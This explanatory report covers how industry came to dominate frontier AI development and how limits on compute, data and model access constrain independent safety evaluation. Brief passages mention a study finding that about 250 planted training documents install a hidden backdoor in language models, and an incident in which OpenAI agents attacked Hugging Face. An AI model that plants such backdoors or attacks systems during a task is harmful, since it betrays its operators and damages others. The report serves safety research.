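# The gap between academic and industry AI research, and its effect on independent safety evaluation

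## Who does AI research in universities and companies, and how did they grow apart?

Universities, companies, government bodies and non-profit organisations all do artificial intelligence (AI) research. Until the mid-2010s, a university group could still build one of the best systems in the world. Today companies build nearly all the most capable systems, while universities write most of the papers. This split matters for safety because companies also run most of the tests behind their claims that a system is safe to release. Outsiders who want to check these claims have less computing power and less access to the system, and they usually start later.

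### Researchers, developers and evaluators

An academic researcher is someone whose main research post is at a university or a public research institute. A developer is a company that trains and sells AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models. Third-party evaluators do not have to be academics. METR is a non-profit, the UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and some firms test models for a fee.

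In practice, these categories overlap. Some professors hold joint appointments and spend part of the week at a company. Others hold only an academic post but pay their students from a company grant or run experiments on computing credits donated by a company. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) examined author affiliations in 14,686 papers from five leading computer vision conferences between 2010 and 2019. It counted government laboratories and non-profits as academia, though another team could reasonably have classified them differently. The share of authors with both company and university affiliations rose from under 1% to 9%. The share of papers with at least one company author rose from under 20% to over 40%. Nearly all of that growth came from papers that company staff wrote with academics, which rose from 15% to 37%. Papers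 by company staff alone never exceeded 6%, so the typical industry paper in 2019 had academic co-authors.

In *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, a dissertation that draws on interviews with 12 researchers, Work (2016) concedes that the line between industry and academia is "somewhat crude". The line is also blurred in the sources of statistics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best-known yearly survey of the field, comes from a university institute, but Google and OpenAI support it and company employees helped write it, as Quartz reported.

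### How a model is made, and what outsiders see of it

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the program that passes inputs through them. Most of the models that worry safety researchers are language models. In pre-training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample answers, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them.

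Compute is the computing power that goes into training, running or testing a model. Researchers count total compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for training is

C = 6 × N × D,

or six operations for each parameter (N) on each token (D). Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to a public database of models that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, works this through for Llama 2-70B, a Meta model of 2023 with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text. The rule gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI also worked from the hardware side: 1,720,320 chip-hours, at about 312 trillion operations a second and 40% utilisation, come to 7.7 × 10²³. The two estimates lie within 10% of each other. Outsiders can therefore often work out how much compute a model took even when the developer keeps quiet about it, provided that something about its size or its hardware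 gets out. They can seldom reconstruct anything else about training.

Developers test a model while they train it and again before release. They measure how well it writes code or solves mathematics problems, whether it helps users do dangerous things, and how it behaves when it can act on a computer by itself. They run much of this testing on unfinished versions, in environments that they built and do not share. Outsiders learn about it mainly from the system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks that the developer publishes with the model. Developers invite a few third-party evaluators to test a model before release.

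Developers release models in several ways. Many offer a model only through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send inputs and receive outputs without having the model itself. Others publish the weights, producing an open-weight model that anyone with enough compute can download, run and alter. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 whose release Stanford HAI tracked, 45 were released through an API, the most common route. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95, and only four came with open-source training code. Stanford HAI judges that this makes it harder for external researchers to reproduce results and validate safety claims.

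Once people start using a model, its developer can see much of how it is used, such as what people ask and which requests trigger its safeguards, while an outsider sees only their own conversations. Most academics get access to a new model on the same day as the general public, through the same interface.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can lose the label as better ones are released. Epoch AI needs a rule it can apply to thousands of entries, so it uses training compute instead of capability. Its *Records* defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top five by training compute at release, while its *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the top ten. The number of frontier models therefore depends on which rule is used.

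### How the balance moved

AI has had a commercial side since the 1950s, when both companies and universities ran experiments. Expert systems boomed in the 1980s, and nearly every major American corporation had an AI group. These programs apply hand-written rules to tasks such as recommending a medical treatment. They disappointed, and by the 1990s companies associated AI with overpromising.

Universities used to be well ahead of companies in AI research, according to counts in a 2023 *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Only 22% of papers at leading AI conferences had an industry co-author in 2000, and companies built only 11% of the largest models in 2010. Eastwood, summarising the paper in *Study*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, wrote that universities and companies split AI research fairly evenly until the early 2000s. That description fits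 better if it means that either side could produce a leading result. The *Science* paper also tracked who held the top score on 20 benchmarks, standard tests that let researchers compare systems. Before 2017, companies held it 62% of the time, alone or with universities, which leaves 38% for universities alone.

The change began with AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto presented in 2012. It sorted photographs into categories far better than its rivals and was an early success of deep learning, which trains networks of many layers directly on raw examples. Deep learning kept improving as researchers used more examples and more compute. Companies had both, because their services produced data as a by-product (WhatsApp users, an example from the *Science* paper, were sending roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020)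 and they could pay for the machines. Companies also hired more of the researchers. Google acquired DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 for a price that Work puts at $400 million to $600 million, and by 2020 almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America were going to companies, up from 21% in 2004.

Other sciences also have a gap between academia and industry. In pharmaceuticals, Thompson told Eastwood, academics can identify a new drug target at reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to industry. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* describes a similar division of labour in AI that held for decades until a few companies began to erase it. Basic and applied AI research are now harder to separate. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as basic research in 2017, and companies were building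 it into products almost at once. Researchers who want to study what such a system can do need the whole system, which was expensive by then.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. These figures are three-year averages based on the ten models with the most parameters each year. On the benchmarks they studied, the share of the time that companies held the top score, alone or with universities, rose to 91% from 2020 on. In image recognition, company models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones in 2021.

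Parameter count is only a proxy for capability, though it was a fairly good one in those years. The 91% also counts every joint project as a company project, so it shows how rarely universities led without a company but is a weaker guide to how often companies led without a university.

### Who builds the notable models now

Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry. Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other organizations and one from academia alone. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

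The 11%, 96% and 91.6% figures don't form a single trend, because they measure different things. The *Science* paper covers the ten largest models of a year, while Stanford HAI uses a much broader list from Epoch AI. The *Science* series would be hard to continue today because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts for several of their biggest models.

So a lot hangs on the word "notable". Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

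- over 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million (in 2023 dollars) or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
- comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Large companies meet the cost and user criteria for Epoch AI's list almost automatically because of their size, and a costly model qualifies even if it advances nothing. A university model normally has to qualify through performance, citations or historical importance. Citations take years to accumulate, so a university model from 2025 has had little chance to qualify that way. (The citation threshold is uncertain, but Epoch AI's *AI Models* gives it as 1,000.) Epoch AI also finds new models partly by watching news coverage and the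 releases of key laboratories. It adds prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months to appear. These criteria and methods raise the companies' share of the list, especially for the latest year.

The counts also depend on how models are sorted by sector. A model counts as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), which charts the same Epoch AI data. Under that rule, a model with eight company authors and two professors is an industry model. Universities take part in more notable models than the single academic one suggests. In Stanford HAI's tally by organisation for 2025, Tsinghua University appears on four and the University of Illinois on three. The totals also differ between versions of the same report. The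 *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable American models for 2025 and 30 Chinese ones, while the web version of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35.

Better rules seem very unlikely to reduce companies' share of the 2025 list to half, because Epoch AI would have to have missed about 80 notable models from outside industry. The second digit of "91.6%" is unreliable, but the finding that companies account for the overwhelming majority of the list is reliable.

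Academia still publishes far more AI research than industry. According to the AI Index, academia produced 68.1% of the 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation, and industry produced 11.5%. Academia also produced more of the 100 most-cited publications than any other sector in every year from 2021 to 2024, while the number from industry alone fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024.

Universities lead in cited work largely because they publish many more papers. The average company paper gets more citations than the average academic one. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites an estimate that articles involving companies get about twice the citations of articles without them. In the computer vision data of Kotseruba and colleagues, the totals work out to roughly 10 citations per purely academic paper and 23 per company-only paper. The industry-only category also understates companies' role.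 Google's name is on seven of the top 100 for 2024, more than the whole industry-only category, so at least one of those seven must be joint work that Stanford HAI counts elsewhere.

### Five differences that bear on safety claims

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson want enough capacity outside the companies to audit company models or build alternatives in the public interest. They do not call for universities to regain a fixed share of the field. Five differences between universities and companies hinder this outside work: compute, data, testing access, publication timing and incentives.

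Suppose a developer states in a system card that its new model almost never helps a user break into a computer network. To check a claim about such rare events, a tester has to run the model a great many times, and each run of a long task costs money. A tester who wants to know what made the model behave this way may also need to train a second one, which takes compute. Thompson made the same point to Eastwood about fairness audits, where one method is to build a different model for comparison. The tester also needs data, since only the developer knows what real users ask and whether the test questions were similar.

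What testers can conclude from a result depends on their access to the model. A tester using the public API may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or a separate filter, and the developer may close the account of someone who keeps asking how to break into networks. Even if the study succeeds, the developer may replace the model before the paper is written and peer reviewed. Incentives can also discourage this work, because developers have products to sell and academics usually earn more credit for a new method than for carefully repeating someone else's test.

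## How large is the difference in computing power, and can public computers reduce it?

Estimates of the computing gap between academia and industry range from about fivefold to more than a thousandfold, even though compute should be the easiest of the five differences to measure, since anyone can count chips and look up their speeds. Most of that range arises because some estimates compare the machine used for a single paper, while others compare everything a company owns.

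### How the gap opened

Before 2012, most AI researchers in companies and universities used the same general-purpose processors. AlexNet was trained on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once and were then used mainly for video games. Its success made GPUs the field's standard tool, and researchers without them fell behind.

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treated the rise of deep learning in 2012 as a natural experiment, because almost nobody had expected it. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and some on subjects that deep learning affected much less, such as software engineering. They used the non-AI conferences to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off, a technique called the generalized synthetic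 control method. They measured the effect as the difference between this estimate and the actual number.

Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the estimate, compared with an average of only 23 papers per computer science conference. There is also a gap among universities. Those ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more papers than the estimate, while those ranked from 201 to 300 published 14 fewer and those from 301 to 500 published five fewer.

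The study's evidence about the cause is weaker. Ahmed and Wahed did not measure compute, but inferred its role from the wording of the papers, which showed that large technology companies published more on deep learning than universities did. Those companies were also hiring professors and had better data, which could also have contributed to the gains. If researchers moved from other subjects into AI, the comparison conferences would have shrunk, making the gains look larger than they were.

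In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied the training compute of 650 notable models. They counted a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up only of company researchers built around 81%. The threshold for the top quarter rises as models grow, so a general increase in model size cannot explain the fall in the academic share.

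ProtT5-XXL, which works on protein sequences, was the largest model from an academic-led team that Besiroglu and colleagues found among those that learn from unlabelled data, as language models do. Its team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government facility, but the model took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model. Chinese organisations produced a notable share of the large models from outside industry. Besiroglu and colleagues link this to generous state support for laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

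The fivefold estimate comes from the same study, in which Besiroglu and colleagues examined the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a major machine learning conference. Teams with company authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. About 30% of the company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, while some had nothing better than universities had. These comparisons use peak speeds for the machines that authors chose to mention, so they don't account for how long each experiment ran or how many failed attempts came before it.

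Much of this gap is due to money, but large clusters also need engineers who can keep many chips working together, and PhD students usually work alone or in small teams. Some of the gap is also due to choice. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academics study a wider range of topics, many of which need little compute, while companies put more effort into making small improvements to methods that are already commercially successful.

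### What a university group can train

For whole organisations, the ratios are much larger. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) puts companies' compute at more than 1,000 times that of universities. Princeton University announced that it would buy 300 H100s, then Nvidia's best AI chips, in the same week that Meta announced an order for 350,000. Harvard had bought 384, and the company xAI was training a model on a cluster of 100,000. A company divides its chips among products, paying users and many research teams, so no single researcher at Meta had the use of all 350,000. These figures are also from 2024, and the largest companies have kept adding computing power since then.

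Academics with any access to compute typically have between one and eight GPUs, according to Stanford HAI. This may not be independent evidence, because *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same range two months earlier. Its survey covered 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some of the better-equipped could keep theirs for weeks. Only 10% had access to any H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The team recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so people with complaints about compute may have been more likely to respond.

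Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated what such a group could pre-train from scratch. They chose models with published training recipes, including Pythia, a family of open language models. For each combination of model and machine, they timed a few training steps and used them to project how long the full run would take. They also tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques, such as splitting the model's state across several GPUs. The saved memory can be used for larger batches of training text, which sometimes speeds up training.

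The original developers of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues reduced this to 72 GPU-days, or 18 days on four A100s, Nvidia chips from the generation before the H100. With default settings, the same four chips would have taken 41 days. The table gives the researchers' projected training times in days.

| Model | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
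|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Pythia-1B | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 170 | 77 | 32 |

So a well-equipped group willing to wait could train a model of about three billion parameters, or one of seven billion if it had exclusive use of the machine for eleven weeks. Models of this size are useful for finding out which part of a training method makes a model perform well. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Researchers first credited its success to its training objective, and it took three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

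A frontier model is another matter. Assume a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 600 times the compute of Llama 2-70B, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (roughly 40% of an H100's peak). Then

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 40,000 chip-years.

Eight chips would take about 5,000 years to train such a model. Princeton's 300 would take around 130 years, and xAI's 100,000 would take a little under five months. These figures understate the gap, because eight chips would almost certainly not have enough memory to train the model at all.

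### What it costs to run a test

Few safety studies require anyone to train a frontier model. Most start with a finished model, and running one is far cheaper than training it. The bill is roughly

cost = number of tasks × attempts per task × cost of one attempt.

Testing a model on a short question costs very little. Tests cost much more when the model works as an agent, using tools and taking many steps on one task, or reasons at length about a hard problem. When Epoch AI ran models on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematics problems, it allowed $300 per problem. One pass through the set at that limit costs $20,400, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. An academic group could buy a machine with eight A100s, one of the better computers in its field, for less than that, as Khandelwal and colleagues put the price at under $200,000.

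Testing for rare misbehaviour takes many runs. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures therefore needs about 3/p runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below p. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. For a single prompt, those runs would cost $30 at one cent each, or $900,000 at $300 each.

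The compute a safety study needs depends more on its method than on its subject. Pre-training experiments and long agent tests need the most. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), studying the internals of a small open-weight model and asking a model short questions need only a few GPUs or a modest API budget. Most academics already work this way. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70–80% used GPUs for things like fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% pre-trained models, and these had fewer than a billion parameters.

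A tester may also have the wrong kind of compute. A university's GPUs are useful for testing open-weight models, but a closed model is available only through an API, so testers have to pay the developer for each token or get free credits from it.

### Researchers who would rather have people

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence against treating compute as the main problem. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed US researchers for the paper, mostly in June 2022, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey were academics. When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for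 unique data.

Gelles and colleagues also asked respondents what they would spend money on first if their project's budget doubled. About half would hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would buy compute. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43% had not rejected any projects because of compute in the past two years. One wrote that "there's a ton of research that could be done on much smaller scales". Another deliberately chose projects that were not limited by compute and thought there were enough of them for several lifetimes.

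Academics and company researchers reported using about the same number of GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive project. This may still be consistent with the fivefold gap at NeurIPS, because one GPU can do as much computation in an hour as another does in several. Khandelwal and colleagues list a peak speed of 70 trillion operations a second for the RTX 3090, a desktop chip popular with academics, and 310 trillion for the A100. Two researchers could therefore report equal GPU-hours while one had more than four times the compute. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may use slower chips, but they prefer GPU-hours to dollars because many academics use machines that their university has already paid for and would report a cost of zero.

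The survey is also old, with most of its answers collected five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fewer than 2% of its pool of about 31,000 researchers took part. Researchers who had already chosen topics suited to their equipment would report few problems with it. The answer about choosing projects that a lack of compute does not block fits this explanation as well as the view that compute matters little.

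The conclusion that people are scarcer than chips is probably still sound for most AI research, but it is less reassuring for safety evaluation. In the survey, academics who already used a lot of compute worried most about getting enough of it, though there were few of them. Gelles and colleagues conclude that compute shortages affect a small minority, mainly those who work on very large models. Many of the outsiders who could check a frontier developer's claims belong to that minority.

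### Public computing in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American attempt to share computing with researchers who lack it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, started a pilot in January 2024. The pilot has supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In September 2026 NSF announced a seemingly permanent operations centre for NAIRR, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center in partnership with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will coordinate the organisations that lend machines, run a national portal and train users. Congress has yet to give NAIRR a permanent basis in law, although in 2026 a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill that would do so.

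A NAIRR project can use a supercomputer for a month or one GPU for an afternoon, so the count of eight hundred projects is weak evidence that NAIRR can support studies that need a lot of computing power. The count also doesn't show how many of the projects test AI systems for safety.

NSF does not expect to match the companies. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reported that Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said in January 2026 that there would be capabilities "at the very highest end that NSF will be priced out of". She wanted broad access to the level below and thought researchers had to stay within "shooting distance" of the top, or they could not take an idea from a first test to a large one. By that standard, a group that can train a seven-billion-parameter model may be close enough to study training methods, but it is far from reproducing a frontier agent's behavior.

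A newer NSF programme offers up to ten regional AI hubs a total of $100 million. The hubs are meant to improve access to AI infrastructure, which NSF describes as "highly uneven" across the country. NSF's money will mostly pay for coordination, staff development and teaching, while states, universities, companies and philanthropists contribute towards the computers. Safety researchers could benefit from a hub, but the programme's purpose is to use AI in scientific discovery, which gives safety testing no priority over biology or physics.

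### The UK's AI Research Resource

More information is public about the British equivalent, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives researchers, start-ups and public bodies free time on national supercomputers. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, each containing an H100-generation GPU. The other original machine, Dawn in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The government has since paid £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity in Cambridge sixfold, as DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) announced.

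These computers are enormous by academic standards, but under the assumptions used earlier, all of Isambard-AI would need more than seven years for the frontier training run that xAI's 2024 cluster could finish in five months. No research group gets the whole machine. Researchers apply through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, for a fixed number of GPU-hours. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Gateway route for first-time users, and UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes the Innovator route for larger projects. The largest awards come from special calls, such as the one in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. The right-hand columns of the table convert each award into a number of GPUs running continuously and a share of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run.

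| Route | GPU-hours | Period | GPUs running constantly | Share of frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | up to 5 | up to 0.003% |
| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 | 0.01–0.04% |
| AI for Science call | 200,000–1,000,000 | 6 months | 46–228 | 0.06–0.3% |

Researchers can still do a lot with these tiny shares of computing time. Training Pythia-6.9B from scratch would take eight H100s 32 days, or about 6,100 GPU-hours, which even a Gateway award could cover. The largest award could cover a model like Llama 2-70B, which would take about 580,000 GPU-hours at the assumed speed. A British university group with that award and enough engineers could therefore match Llama 2-70B three years after Meta released it.

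Sources disagree about whether the UK's public AI computers have enough capacity to meet demand. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that Isambard-AI had around 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users in its first year, and that every call for time attracted more requests than it could meet. Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (November 2026) reports that the first official evaluation of AIRR, by the consultancy London Economics, found capacity had been sufficient. The evaluation covers the set-up and early operation of the machines, so the sources may disagree partly because they cover different periods. London Economics also said that demand was starting to reach the system's limits, particularly as the government's Sovereign AI fund gives time to start-ups.

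Universities were the heaviest users in the evaluation, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. If Isambard-AI ran constantly for a year and divided its time evenly among 1,000 projects, each would get about 48,000 GPU-hours, or five or six GPUs running all year. That is within the range of one to eight GPUs that academics reported before the machine existed, although its GPUs are much better. Actual shares are very uneven. A University College London team building models for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages has used over half a million GPU-hours, while a Manchester group adapted an air pollution model in two days on eight GPUs. Prima Mente, a company working on dementia, got a million GPU-hours through the Sovereign AI fund, about 2% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

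The newest survey of users is in a separate government-commissioned study of demand, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, which asked people how they get compute now and what they expect to need. National facilities account for just under a third of academic use in the results that Salmon reported, though Technopolis warned that the survey probably drew too many people who already use those facilities. The study also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of the UK's demand for advanced compute, and that current demand for AI compute is 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year. These two estimates are hard to reconcile, because Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million hours a year, well under 1% of the lower figure. The 15% may reflect the survey's respondents more than the country as a whole.

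At least two safety studies, both involving the UK's AI Security Institute, have benefited from Isambard-AI. Geodesic Research trained language models from scratch and found that stories about dangerous AI in the training data made the models behave badly. The AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and The Alan Turing Institute, planted malicious documents in training data and found that about 250 were enough to install a hidden weakness, almost regardless of the model's size. Both studies required control over pre-training, and the second also required models of several sizes. Few university groups could have done either study on four GPUs. According to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, training a large language model from scratch was not possible in the UK before the machine opened.

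These are two of ten projects that the University of Bristol chose to publicize, so they don't show what share of the computing hours goes to safety, and the university does not give that figure. London Economics had to evaluate AIRR against aims that included "safer AI", according to the contract notice in BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. Salmon's account of the findings covers innovation, skills and partnerships, but includes no result for safety. Besiroglu and colleagues had argued that public compute should go to work that companies are likely to neglect, with scrutiny of large models and AI safety as the top priorities. The priorities that UKRI names for its million-hour awards include materials science, nuclear fusion and quantum technologies, but not AI safety.

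The UK plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, to 420 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), according to Computer Weekly's *Dawn supercomputer gets sixfold boost thanks to £36m funding injection*. Isambard-AI's advertised speed of about 20 exaflops is a peak figure, roughly nine times what its chips would sustain under the assumptions used here. Measured by peak speed, 420 exaflops is equivalent to about 110,000 of its superchips. If the plan succeeds, UK researchers will share about as much computing power in 2030 as xAI used to train one model in 2024. Public computers also fall behind if they are not expanded. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers within a year.

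More GPU-hours would help academics train models and run open-weight ones. Bristol is also preparing a service that will run models for researchers, which should make large tests of open-weight models easier. For testing closed models, money is more useful because it can pay for API calls. Researchers cannot use GPU-hours on Isambard-AI to test a closed frontier model unless its developer agrees to put the weights on the machine, and AIRR awards come with no funding. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government should provide, more respondents chose grants than compute.

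## What data do companies hold that academics cannot study?

An academic with an unlimited API budget still could not see other people's conversations with a closed model, its training text, the alerts from its safeguards or its developer's unpublished test results. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that without such data outsiders can hardly verify a company's safety claims.

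### Four kinds of data

| Data | Who has it | Safety question it could answer | What outsiders use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Did the model see the test in advance? Where did a behaviour come from? | Open datasets, checks for memorised text |
| Records of real use | The developer and businesses that build on its API | How often do users meet a given harm? | Public chat logs, companies' own summaries |
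| Incident and monitoring logs | Whoever runs the system | How often do safeguards fail, and what happened first? | Press reports, incident databases |
| Results of internal tests | The developer and any evaluators it invites | Is the published score typical? | System cards, public rankings |

Nobody outside a company can search a closed model's training data, so outsiders can't check directly whether it contains a test's questions. A model that saw the questions during training can score well by remembering the answers. Outsiders look for this by giving the model the first half of a question and seeing whether it can recite the rest, but this can miss cases because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Training data can also show where a behaviour came from, as it did in the AI Security Institute's study of planted documents.

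Even developers don't see everything about how people use their models. A business that builds a customer service bot on an API writes the bot's instructions and chooses many of its filters. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well such businesses use safeguards. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer can't see how they use it.

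Incident databases mostly contain cases that reached the press. They can show that a harm is possible but not how common it is, since ten reported cases could come from a thousand conversations or a billion. Companies sometimes publish cases too. In 2025 Anthropic described people using its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots, but it chose which cases to describe. Outsiders occasionally see more after a serious incident, as METR did when it examined how OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026.

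Developers decide which internal test results go in their system cards, and companies' transparency scores have been falling. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

### How little research covers systems in use

Strauss and colleagues measured how much published research deals with the risks of AI systems after release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers and lacked some of OpenAI's, so the team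 took those from the companies' websites. With help from an OpenAI language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

The team then searched all titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. After the adjustment for authorship, 67 company papers (4% of the companies' generative AI research) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities') matched. Only six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural subjects such as persuasion and flattery. None covered addiction or attachment to chatbots, although the company Character.AI already faced lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

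These percentages are a rough guide at best. A keyword search can't distinguish a study of a bank's chatbot from a laboratory test with "financial" in its abstract, and it misses a study of lonely users that contains none of the chosen words. Strauss and colleagues also had two language models sort the papers on testing and evaluation. The models classified about 15–35% as dealing substantively with systems in use, though they left many papers unclassified. This share is well above 4% or 6%, but it comes from a much narrower group of papers.

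The difference between companies and universities is small even though companies have the data and universities don't, which suggests that access to data isn't the only obstacle. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the companies' low figure, but they counted only published work, so a company could be studying these harms and keeping the results to itself. Lack of data probably explains some of the universities' low figure, but academics can interview users or run an experiment in a hospital without any company's logs.

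### Chat logs that anyone can download

Academics mostly rely on two public collections for records of real use. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT through Hugging Face. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from websites that university researchers ran.

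Both collections let academics study real requests, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and let others repeat the analysis. Neither is a representative sample of users, and a larger sample of the same visitors would have the same bias. Programmers and people who don't want to open an account are more likely to look for a chatbot on Hugging Face than someone who wants help with a cover letter. People who know that researchers may publish their conversations also have good reason to leave out private details such as their medical history.

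Data from Chatbot Arena, the ranking site that supplied some of the conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, shows signs of this bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) cites an observation that a release of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded people asking about long documents.

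Researchers can therefore use the public logs to find out that something happens, but the logs are poor for estimating how often it does. The logs are also old, since most of the conversations are with models from 2023 and early 2024, before many people used agents that work on a task for hours.

### What companies publish about their users

Anthropic and OpenAI have published studies based on far better samples. Anthropic's system, Clio (2024), has Claude summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. It then groups similar summaries, describes each group and drops groups that are too small. Analysts can read about the groups without reading the conversations.

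For its Economic Index, first published in February 2025, Anthropic used Clio to match about four million conversations to tasks in a US government database of occupations. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 37% of the total. Strauss and colleagues objected that Clio covered people using Anthropic's app but not businesses using its API. Anthropic added API traffic to the index that September.

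*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), an OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used automated classifiers on messages from about 1.1 million conversations so that no researcher had to read them. About 4% of messages concerned programming, and by mid-2025 more than 70% were unrelated to work. Anthropic's figure for its corresponding category was 37%. The two companies define their categories differently, but the gap is large enough to show that one company's users are a poor guide to another's.

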